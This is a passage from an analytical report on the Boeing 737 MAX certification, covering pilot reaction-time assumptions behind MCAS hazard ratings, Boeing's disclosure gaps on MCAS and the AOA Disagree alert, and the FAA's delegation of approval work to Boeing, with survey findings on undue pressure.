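The new wording would not by itself have stopped the original MCAS. The ban still applies only to failures that the manufacturer has rated catastrophic, and Boeing had rated an MCAS failure "major" in ordinary flight because it expected pilots to correct the problem. To challenge that rating, the FAA would have had to ask what evidence Boeing had about how pilots would react.

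## Testing what pilots were expected to do

The severity of a failure often depends on how the crew responds. If the stabiliser starts moving by itself and the pilots stop it within seconds, the failure adds some work for them and counts as "major". If they stop it too late, the aircraft crashes, and the same failure is catastrophic. A manufacturer that expects pilots to correct a fault can therefore give it a milder rating, which allows a simpler design.

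FAA guidance permits this, partly on condition that the manufacturer shows it has designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions about unwanted MCAS commands:

- pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
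- this would not take exceptional skill or strength;
- pilots would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve any heavy force on the controls;
- they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it assumed the same for all its models. The assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing expected pilots to respond to an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds by treating it as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving when no one has commanded it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the four-second figure to FAA guidance on flight tests. Test pilots who set off a fault on purpose have to wait before correcting it, to allow for the time another pilot would need, usually one second to recognise the fault and three to react.

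Test pilots are told how long to wait before responding to a fault, and manufacturers seem to have used that time to predict how fast airline pilots will respond. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one.

The review team found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure appears in FAA guidance from 1968 and dates from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Crews may watch today's more reliable automation less closely, and automation can hide a fault as it develops. In several FAA studies, pilots from outside the airlines took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that working airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

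A manufacturer could assume, without evidence, that pilots would take one second to recognize a fault, however confusing the fault was. It had to justify its figure only if it assumed less time.

At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser this far in four seconds:

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

The assumption was that pilots could overcome a movement of that size. In the first version of MCAS, a single command reached its 0.6-degree limit in about two seconds, before pilots were expected to respond, so their reaction time hardly affected the movement. The 2016 redesign raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would now stop the stabiliser less than halfway to the limit, while one who took ten would face the full movement. The redesign therefore made the assumption that pilots would react in four seconds much more important.

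Boeing also used a three-second allowance to show that pilots could handle the aircraft with the stabiliser out of position. It tested a displacement of 0.6 units, the distance the pilots' electric trim would move the stabiliser in three seconds. MCAS moved it faster, and a full MCAS command moved it about four times as far as Boeing had tested.

### The simulator test of November 2012

Boeing had early evidence that some pilots would take longer than four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an engineer described in an email of 1 November 2012 how two Boeing test pilots dealt with a runaway stabiliser during a tight turn in a simulator. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the fault and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches, with less teamwork in trimming the nose back up, and found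 the condition "catastrophic". According to Boeing's later documents, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast after reacting so slowly.

Boeing kept the milder "hazardous" rating for tight turns, based on "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Airline pilots trained for a runaway stabiliser, but most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed before the first crash.

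Testing two pilots, one of whom was slow, is not enough to establish how often airline crews would react too slowly. Boeing had also tested only tight turns, and acknowledged in its documents that it had not tried the fault during recovery from a dive. The simulated fault was harsher than the real one in that the stabiliser kept moving until the pilot stopped it, whereas each MCAS command ended by itself. But it was probably easier in other ways, because the pilots were taking part in a test and, judging by the NTSB's account of Boeing's simulator work, probably had no other alarms to deal with. The result was still a good reason to test more pilots, and the committee criticised Boeing for not following it up.

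Boeing instead recorded the slow reaction in at least six internal documents on the requirements for MCAS, dated from July 2015 to June 2018. The wording hardly changed from one document to the next, and the last came out more than a year after the FAA approved the aircraft. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives wrote, reviewed, approved or received copies of these documents. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

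Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for his interview with committee staff. He added he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. But the rating depended on how many pilots would intervene in time, and the simulator result was evidence about that.

### What the simulator tests left out

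The NTSB found a more basic problem with Boeing's simulator tests. To imitate an MCAS failure, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing said it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

In both crashes, though, the cause was a false angle-of-attack reading, which also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert. Neither Boeing's tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots evaluate MCAS again in a motion simulator and decided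 to keep the same hazard ratings.

The NTSB set out what the crews did on the three flights where MCAS responded to a false reading:

| Flight | Length of first MCAS command | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | 10 seconds | Trimmed the nose up after each of several commands, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | 10 seconds | Trimmed the nose up after each command, but not fully after the last few | Crashed |
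| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | 9 seconds | Partly corrected the first command, then used the cutout switches after the second | Crashed |

The pilots could have interrupted MCAS at any time with their trim switches. But on all three flights the first command ran for its full length, so no crew, including the one that landed safely, trimmed against it within four seconds.

Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in separate bursts.

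### What the NTSB asked the FAA to change

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to review every MAX safety assessment that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts they might face. Boeing should change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB asked for the same review of every other airliner approved in the United States, and wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

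It also asked the FAA to work with human-factors experts on reliable ways to test assumptions about pilots, and then write these methods into its regulations and guidance. The last two recommendations were that the FAA set design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts go off together, and then require airliners to have these systems.

The FAA had known about these weaknesses for years. In 1996 one of its teams warned that secondary alarms could make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. A joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 found that there was no method for estimating how likely a particular design was to cause pilot error.

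However, better alerts may not be enough. The NTSB compared the two crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 in the Atlantic. That plane, an Airbus A330, had a central display of faults, which the 737 lacked. French investigators concluded that the display's successive messages had not helped the crew quickly diagnose the blocked airspeed probes or find the right procedure.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine every failure rated "major" because pilots were expected to deal with it, and determine whether it could be catastrophic.

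Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. But according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, he stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore left open whether a competent crew should have coped.

### The case against the pilots and airlines

William Langewiesche, a journalist and pilot, argued in The New York Times Magazine that a competent crew should have recognised the malfunction as a variant of a simple runaway trim. He called the crashes "a textbook failure of airmanship", as quoted in The Independent, and said the pilots also flew too fast at low altitude and neglected to reduce power. His criticism extended beyond the individual pilots. The subheading of his article, *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?* (Langewiesche, 2019), accepts that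 malfunctions caused the crashes but calls an industry that puts unprepared pilots in the cockpit "just as guilty".

The Ethiopian flight gives this argument some support. The cutout switches stop MCAS but also disable the pilots' electric trim, so pilots must move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn as speed rises and as the stabiliser gets further out of position. The crew used the switches too early, while the stabiliser was still out of position. They later turned the electric trim back on, although the FAA's directive after the first crash had told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

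Boeing had also prepared poorly for this mistake. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the manual should emphasize using the electric trim first, more than it did, and that the FAA should consider what happens when a crew uses the switches too early. When the team tried Boeing's engineering simulator, the hand wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft.

Lion Air's maintenance failures also contributed to the first crash. A proper test of the replacement sensor, or a log entry about the previous crew's use of the cutout switches, might well have prevented it. But such failures cannot explain the second crash, since the Ethiopian aircraft took off with no known faults.

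The flight of 28 October shows that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could still save the aircraft. The captain switched off the electric trim, turned it back on to test the diagnosis, and switched it off again when the problem returned almost at once. But MCAS had activated several times before the crew first switched off the trim. An airliner also normally has only two pilots, and this crew had help from a third, who was free to watch while the others flew.

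### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The NTSB agreed with the Ethiopian investigators that MCAS played a part in the crash, but thought the crew's response and the airline's poor preparation also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB said Ethiopian Airlines had failed to train its pilots for an unexpected nose-down movement, according to WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash* (2022).

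France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, also objected. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the BEA and the NTSB complained that the Ethiopian report had ignored or suppressed information from both flight recorders. The French objection deserves some weight because the BEA's investigators had helped to read the recorders and had little reason to protect Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in France.

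The NTSB also considered it misleading to say that pilots lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent a description of it to all MAX operators on 10 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The airline therefore had information that Lion Air had not had, but sending an airline a description does not train its pilots.

The two sides also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian authorities blamed electrical problems that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft, and said they had found no evidence of a bird strike. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. It had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence for this, but they left it out of their report. It also objected that they gave no details to support their own explanation, according to Claims Journal's *US Board Says Boeing Max Likely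 Hit a Bird Before 2019 Crash* (2023).

The answer affects whether a manufacturing defect contributed to the crash, but it does little to excuse the design of MCAS. Airliners regularly hit birds, and some earlier strikes had damaged angle-of-attack sensors. If a bird broke this one, a foreseeable accident was enough to make MCAS push the nose down.

### The case for the pilots

Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress in June 2019 that "the startle factor is real and it is huge". He said sudden danger makes it harder to analyse a problem quickly and act on it. According to the magazine Flying, he later rejected Langewiesche's argument, saying that MCAS was fatally flawed and that its failure did not look like an ordinary runaway.

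The Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, objected most strongly to Boeing's silence about MCAS. When Boeing officials met the union in November 2018, one of them argued that MCAS did not depend on a single point of failure because the "trained pilot" was part of the system. Dan Carey, then the union's president, told Congress that the pilots were the only backup, but that Boeing had not told them about the system they were backing up. Carey had members to defend, but his argument is sound. The first Lion Air crew to face the problem recovered without knowing about MCAS, but that knowledge could have helped the second crew. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them.

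Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House committee that the warnings from an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of a runaway stabiliser, which slowed diagnosis. She added that even after the first crash, the FAA's directive listed many possible symptoms without explaining MCAS or requiring training on it. The committee also cites a 2016 University of North Dakota dissertation in which Michael Gillen found that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities. That is far longer than four seconds, though pilots can take some correct actions before then.

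### What each side can show

Langewiesche and the NTSB have good evidence that the pilots' actions affected the outcome. One crew recovered from the fault, and the Ethiopian crew might have survived if they had trimmed the nose up before switching off the electric trim and then left it off. Airlines learn less from an investigation that plays this down.

Poor airmanship does not justify Boeing's hazard rating. Boeing was selling the MAX around the world, so its assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds had to hold for the crews who would fly it, including any poorly trained ones. The more common such crews are, the less reasonable that assumption was. Simulator training might have improved pilots' responses, but Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid it.

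The pilots' defenders can show that the four-second figure had little evidence behind it and that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. But three flights, with crews that differed in what they knew and how much help they had, are too few to show that most well-trained crews would have failed.

The problem with the reaction-time guidance was mainly a missing rule. Boeing used a figure that the FAA accepted, and no regulation specifically required Boeing to test it on ordinary airline pilots with all the alarms going off. But Boeing had reason to doubt the figure, because one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react.

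## Reporting changes and faults to the regulator and the users

Boeing never told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react in the simulator. Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had not been required to report this. The committee agreed but called the silence "inexcusable" and argued for a disclosure requirement.

### What Boeing had to disclose

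During certification, the FAA learns about a design mainly from documents. A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that a system meets the rules and which analyses it will submit. If the design changes, the plan has to change too. Committee staff asked Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, who would have been responsible for telling the FAA about a change to MCAS. He replied that "the certification plans would have to be updated".

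Boeing did not have to share its internal working papers, including the sheets that listed the requirements for MCAS and recorded the slow reaction in the simulator.

Boeing also had much freedom in what it told airlines and pilots. It gave each airline a flight crew operations manual, which describes the aircraft's systems and procedures. It could add to the manual with a bulletin, or send airlines a "Fleet Team Digest" about problems found in service. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which manages pilot training requirements, usually reviewed the manual because training material might refer to it, but did not formally approve it.

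Boeing had much less freedom over the aircraft themselves. Once the FAA had approved the design, every aircraft Boeing built had to include every feature in it, whether or not safety depended on that feature.

### Removing MCAS from the manual

At least one airline, Southwest, had heard of MCAS by July 2014. That month Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot, and a colleague gave the airline a 75-page presentation on training for the MAX. Two slides described MCAS as a function that automatically moved the stabiliser near a stall, outside normal flight. Southwest's pilots did not receive this information.

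Forkner became the 737's chief technical pilot in 2015. On 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved the stronger version of MCAS at 8:00 a.m., according to the committee's timeline. At 11:16 a.m. Forkner emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group to ask whether Boeing could take MCAS out of the manual and the training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

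The official agreed. Nobody had told the group about the redesign, and its staff learned of it only after the Lion Air crash.

Forkner's description fit the old MCAS better than the new one, although airliners rarely fly at low speed near a stall either. Either version would have been noticeable if a false sensor reading had triggered it.

The committee could not interview Forkner or establish whether he knew about the redesign when he sent the email. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about it. Both men thought someone should have told Forkner's team about the redesign, but neither was certain that anyone had. The committee concluded that it was "unclear if these actions were coordinated".

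The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* is less cautious about the motive. According to that article, Boeing removed MCAS from the manual, through Forkner, to avoid scrutiny that might have led to simulator training. Forkner certainly cared about avoiding simulator training, as his other messages show:

- In February 2015 he warned Leverkuhn, Teal and others that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines, because there were too few simulators.
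- In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing "will not allow" foreign regulators to require simulator sessions.
- In December 2017 he boasted that talking airlines out of simulator training had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

These messages make the motive plausible, but they are not evidence that he knew MCAS had changed that morning. He sent two of them about a year or more after the request.

The court cases do not settle the question either. In *Victims Families Proffer* (2022), a court filing, the families of people killed in the crashes say Boeing expanded MCAS after Forkner and other employees told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that it was limited to high-speed turns. The Justice Department's fraud charge against Boeing covers a period starting around November 2016, months after the manual request. A jury acquitted Forkner in March 2022, according to a Union College guide to the case.

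Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission at a hearing in October 2019. He said Boeing wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details". He had a point, since a manual full of details that pilots never use is harder to search in an emergency. But the committee pointed out that the employees who discussed MCAS in 2013 had said they wanted to play it down to avoid the cost of extra certification work and training.

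The omission also made a fault harder to diagnose. Indonesia's investigators noted that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the older speed trim function, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. At the same hearing, John Hamilton, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said the company now understood that pilots wanted more information and would add it to the manuals.

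### How three FAA offices handled one redesign

Boeing did tell part of the FAA about the redesign. Its engineers' 30 March presentation included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new MCAS in a simulator in June and in flight in July. Boeing later told the committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had seen it working on test flights.

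The difficulty was that three FAA offices each dealt with a different part of the approval.

| FAA office | Its part in approving the MAX | Did it know about the redesign before the Lion Air crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office (test pilots) | Checking that the aircraft handled as the rules require | Yes |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing the certification work it had delegated to Boeing, including work on MCAS | No |
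| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Managing pilot training requirements | No |

The test pilots were checking the aircraft's handling, which the redesign was meant to improve near a stall. The Aircraft Evaluation Group was responsible for what pilots should read in their manuals, but it still had the old description of MCAS. The oversight office depended on Boeing's certification plans, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated them to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. Each office could therefore approve its own part without anyone considering what the stronger MCAS meant for pilots.

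Boeing and the FAA share the blame for this. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents about the changes. But the FAA's test pilots could have told their colleagues. Courthouse News reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes, while certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told the Inspector General they didn't know about them. No single authority within the FAA oversaw the whole certification, and the House committee thought this had contributed to the lapses.

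The problem went beyond MCAS. In February 2016, a month before the redesign, one of Boeing's authorized representatives complained in an email that some Boeing groups gave detailed plans for moving from testing to certification while others gave none. The representative had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". In July 2017, a member of the FAA's oversight office admitted that the office had not formally coordinated a few changes to another part of the certification with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, and blamed "schedule/availability disconnects".

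Two senior Republicans on the House committee, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, read the Inspector General's findings differently. In *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737 MAX8 Timeline*, published by AJOT, they said the FAA had followed its certification process at the time, relying on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. Even if they are right, that process allowed the FAA to decide on pilot training without knowing what MCAS could do.

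The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended involving the Aircraft Evaluation Group more deeply in certification. It observed that pilots who work on certification may not know enough about airline operations, and that those who evaluate operations may not know enough about certification.

### The AOA Disagree alert

The MAX's approved design included an alert called AOA Disagree. It was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays if the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had made it standard on the previous generation of 737 in 2006, after a customer asked for it. Airlines could also pay for a dial that showed the angle itself, but fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

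The alert was meant to work with or without the dial, but in January 2014 Boeing required its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to link the two. Collins queried the requirement that summer, and in November Boeing decided that the alert should work independently. It did so in the first versions of the software delivered in 2015.

In May 2015, Boeing reported a different fault, in which the alert could appear alongside a marker showing that the sensor data were invalid. Collins fixed this in July by making the alert appear only if the dial was displayed. Boeing accepted the new software after testing it and confirming that the reported fault was gone. Apparently no one at Boeing noticed that the alert would no longer work on aircraft without the dial, which turned out to be more than 80 percent of them.

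Boeing discovered the mistake during tests in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. Its staff assessed the missing alert and decided that it did not make the aircraft unsafe. They put off the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to update the software for the MAX 10. An authorized representative agreed to the delay.

Some employees wanted to tell the airlines. On 5 October 2017 one wrote, "I still think we need a bulletin" to let pilots know what they might be missing. A colleague recommended a Fleet Team Digest instead, because the fault was not considered a safety issue and there was no procedure for crews to follow. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it, and did not tell the FAA about the fault either. Collins believed that Boeing had told its customers.

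The manual Boeing supplied to Lion Air, dated 16 August 2018, included a picture of the alert and explained how it worked, although Boeing had found the fault a year earlier. The alert could not appear on Lion Air's planes because the airline had not bought the dial.

The committee estimates that Boeing had "knowingly delivered" about 200 such aircraft by the time of the crash. It reached this figure by taking 80 percent of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft delivered by November 2018. Some of those left the factory before August 2017, so the number delivered knowingly must be lower.

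Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the Lion Air crash. On 6 November 2018 it sent airlines a bulletin on false sensor readings, which listed the AOA Disagree alert as a possible sign "if the AOA indicator option is installed". It also brought the repair forward, giving Collins revised requirements on 14 November. The FAA approved the new software on 25 February 2019, but Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with it when the FAA grounded the MAX. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought the AOA indicator, and the alert was not working on flight 302.

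### Whether the alert mattered

Boeing called the alert "supplemental information, not necessary for safety of flight", because it did not require pilots to do anything. An FAA review board agreed in February 2019 that the alert's absence did not make the aircraft unsafe. But Boeing also acknowledged that the alert would help crews understand the effects of a failed sensor. That help mattered more on the MAX than on earlier 737s, because a false reading could now activate MCAS.

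The alert might have made the most difference after Lion Air's flight of 28 October. If the captain had seen it and written it up, the engineers in Jakarta would have had a reason to check the sensor that their colleague had just installed in Denpasar. On the two fatal flights, the alert would have shown the crews that the sensors disagreed, but it would not have stopped MCAS or shown what MCAS was doing.

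Boeing still had to make the alert work. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, wrote to the committee in July 2019 that the alert "was not necessary to meet FAA safety regulations", but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to be installed and working on every MAX Boeing produced. Boeing's staff had considered whether the fault was dangerous, but they also needed to check that the aircraft matched the approved design.

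Boeing said publicly in May 2019 that the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the alert to the optional dial. That was true, but Boeing had tested and accepted the software in 2015. Boeing also said that its senior leaders had not known about the problem until after the Lion Air crash. Neither point explains why Boeing kept quiet for more than a year after its engineers found the fault. Muilenburg told the committee, "We made a mistake." Hamilton acknowledged that the aircraft had not matched the specification and said he was not sure why Boeing had not notified its customers.

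### Why the rules were stricter about the alert

The alert requirement is the clearest example of a broken rule in the case. It applied to every aircraft, Boeing knew that most of them did not meet it, and the FAA had granted no exception. As of September 2020, the House committee knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing over it.

The removal of MCAS from the manual is mostly a case of a missing rule. The committee did not identify any requirement that the manual describe MCAS, so the FAA waived no rule by agreeing to the removal. A stronger case can be made that Boeing broke a rule by leaving its certification plans out of date, but the FAA's own draft review found only gaps in what Boeing had submitted, not violations.

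The rules were therefore stricter about the less dangerous of the two omissions. Boeing was not allowed to deliver an aircraft without a working alert that the FAA considered unnecessary for safety, but it could remove the pilots' only description of MCAS by emailing an official who did not know how the software had changed.

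## Choosing who checks the work

The Boeing employee who agreed to delay fixing the AOA Disagree alert was an authorized representative, as were at least four of the people who handled the documents recording the slow reaction in the simulator. Their job was to check Boeing's work on behalf of the FAA, but Boeing chose, paid and supervised them.

### How delegation works

US law lets the FAA hand approval work to qualified people outside the agency, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries do the same. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and others independent consultants. Each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The agency approved every appointment, according to Fortune (2019).

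In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which was fully in place by 2009. The FAA now authorised companies, and experienced ones could appoint their own representatives with little FAA involvement. Boeing appointed about 1,500.

The programme also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that representatives could contact the FAA's oversight office directly only to clarify technical points about how to show compliance. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought the new system lacked that check.

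The FAA can still remove a representative who performs badly, but it rarely does, and the process is slow. Under the older system, the agency once refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about the engineer's work.

A manufacturer must show that its design complies, the FAA must find that it does, and only the FAA can issue the type certificate. The agency is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved with anything new or critical to safety. By that standard, it should have stayed directly involved with MCAS. It at first kept responsibility for the system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing.

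### What the 96 percent figure counts

Accounts of the case often say that Boeing did 96 percent of its own certification work. The origin of that number is unclear, but the Transportation Department's Inspector General reported a very similar one in June 2020. According to that report, which used FAA data, four US manufacturers had approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. AVweb attributes an older, looser figure, "more than 90 percent", to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* traces it to a 2013 government report.

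Such percentages count routine and critical approvals equally. They also combine several manufacturers, and the 94 percent figure is for 2018, the year after the FAA approved the first MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that for the MAX itself, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, or 32 percent. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent.

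The increase is more worrying than the final share because the FAA decided in 2013 to keep most of the tasks, then gave up many of them while Boeing was making MCAS more powerful.

### The case for delegation

A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone at the FAA can. Christopher Hart, who led the international review, told senators that some delegation would probably become increasingly necessary because regulators struggle to hire and keep experts in fast-changing technologies (Hart, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*). He added that his team had taken no position on whether delegation was desirable, but wanted the process to be less bureaucratic so that people would communicate more freely.

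Supporters of delegation also point to the safety record. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. In a statement quoted in HeraldNet's *FAA continues to de-emphasize hands-on scrutiny of safety*, Boeing argued that delegation had improved safety and that the accident rate had fallen even as traffic grew.

That record is impressive, but it is weak evidence for the 2009 programme. Airlines were still flying many aircraft approved before it began, and safety also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. The US figures leave out both MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated those flights. The House committee points out that Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the new programme and that the FAA grounded both. The committee accepts, however, that delegation does not explain every problem with them.

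Another argument is that aircraft manufacturers have good reason to be careful even without a regulator watching, since crashes tend to happen soon and investigators usually find who was responsible. Brookings notes that the risk of being blamed did not seem to deter Boeing, which was under pressure to win approval quickly and keep up with Airbus.

### The case against it

The FAA had few people to supervise Boeing's representatives. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing, only six of them senior. That was one engineer for more than 60 representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new to the work. In 2015 the Inspector General found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up paperwork errors and other minor matters rather than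 problems that could endanger an aircraft.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in oversight by 60 percent. They wrote that expecting a company with a large financial stake to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature". They also thought that audits months or years later would probably miss unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their warning fits what happened with MCAS.

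Concern about delegation is older than the 2009 programme. Roberts reports in *The FAA delegating safety assessments to Boeing is not new* that the FAA faced intense criticism in the mid-1990s for letting Boeing control much of the safety certification of the 777. Returning to the old method of appointing representatives would therefore not satisfy every critic. Hiring more FAA engineers would not be enough either, because Boeing would still pay the representatives.

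### What the representatives did not pass on

The House committee identified four cases in which representatives failed to tell the FAA something it should have known:

- In 2013 a representative approved the plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.
- Between 2015 and 2018 several representatives had documents showing that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react in the simulator.
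- In 2016 a representative questioned MCAS's repeated activation after a test flight.
- In 2017 a representative knew that the AOA Disagree alert did not work on most aircraft.

In the 2016 case the representative noticed the danger and raised it, as he had in 2015 when he asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. But he raised it inside Boeing, where his colleagues reviewed the problem, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments.

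No rule specifically required representatives to report their concerns to the FAA. Except for the alert, where the aircraft did not match the approved design, the problem was this missing rule. The committee believes that giving representatives a clear route to the FAA, and encouraging them to use it, might have made the aircraft safer. That is plausible, but their concerns would also have had to reach the right office within the FAA. The FAA's own test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign and did not tell their colleagues.

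The four cases do not show why the representatives kept quiet. They may have feared the consequences or thought their job ended at checking specific requirements. Two surveys give some evidence about fear.

### What the surveys measured

A whistleblower gave the House committee the results of Boeing's survey of its representatives. The FAA commissioned the other survey, of its own safety staff, from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation.

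| | Boeing's survey | FAA's draft survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2016 | October 2019 to February 2020 |
| People surveyed | Boeing's authorized representatives | All 7,147 staff of the FAA's aviation safety organisation |
| Responses | More than 520; Boeing's slides as cited by the committee give no response rate | 1,814, or 25 percent |
| Pressure | 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" | 56 percent of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought external pressure got in the way of safety decisions |
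| Reporting problems | 29 percent were concerned about consequences if they reported undue pressure | 49 percent believed safety concerns would not be addressed, so they did not report them |

Boeing's survey was about "potential" undue pressure, but the committee sometimes leaves out that word and writes that 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of working for both Boeing and the FAA. Of those who perceived pressure, 80 percent had encountered it more than once.

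If Boeing sent the survey to all 1,500 or so representatives, about a third replied, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. But 39 percent of the 520 respondents is about 200 people. Even if nobody else felt pressure, that is roughly one representative in seven.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, responded at a hearing that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing the procedure doesn't help much if someone is afraid to use it. John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, said that Boeing trained managers in how to treat representatives and that the FAA had audited and accepted the company's follow-up.

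Part 183 of the aviation regulations bars such pressure by requiring a company with delegated authority to keep other duties and interference from affecting its representatives' work for the FAA. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action against Boeing over undue pressure, unrelated to the Lion Air crash. It rejected Boeing's response, then opened two more investigations into possible pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020. None of the three had been resolved when the Inspector General reported in June 2020. If the FAA's suspicions were right, Boeing violated Part 183.

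In the FAA's survey, 43 percent of respondents, and 54 percent of those in the aircraft certification service, did not believe that the agency delegated certification work appropriately. These respondents did not necessarily think the FAA delegated too much, but MITRE's focus groups expressed a general concern that it had.

Some answers were more positive, with 71 percent of respondents saying their immediate manager supported safety and 69 percent saying they were comfortable reporting concerns. Staff seem to have trusted the managers closest to them more than those at the top. The response rate was 25 percent, however, so none of these percentages can safely be applied to the whole workforce. The survey also took place while Congress and the press were criticising the FAA over the MAX, which may have affected the answers.

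### When FAA managers overruled their engineers

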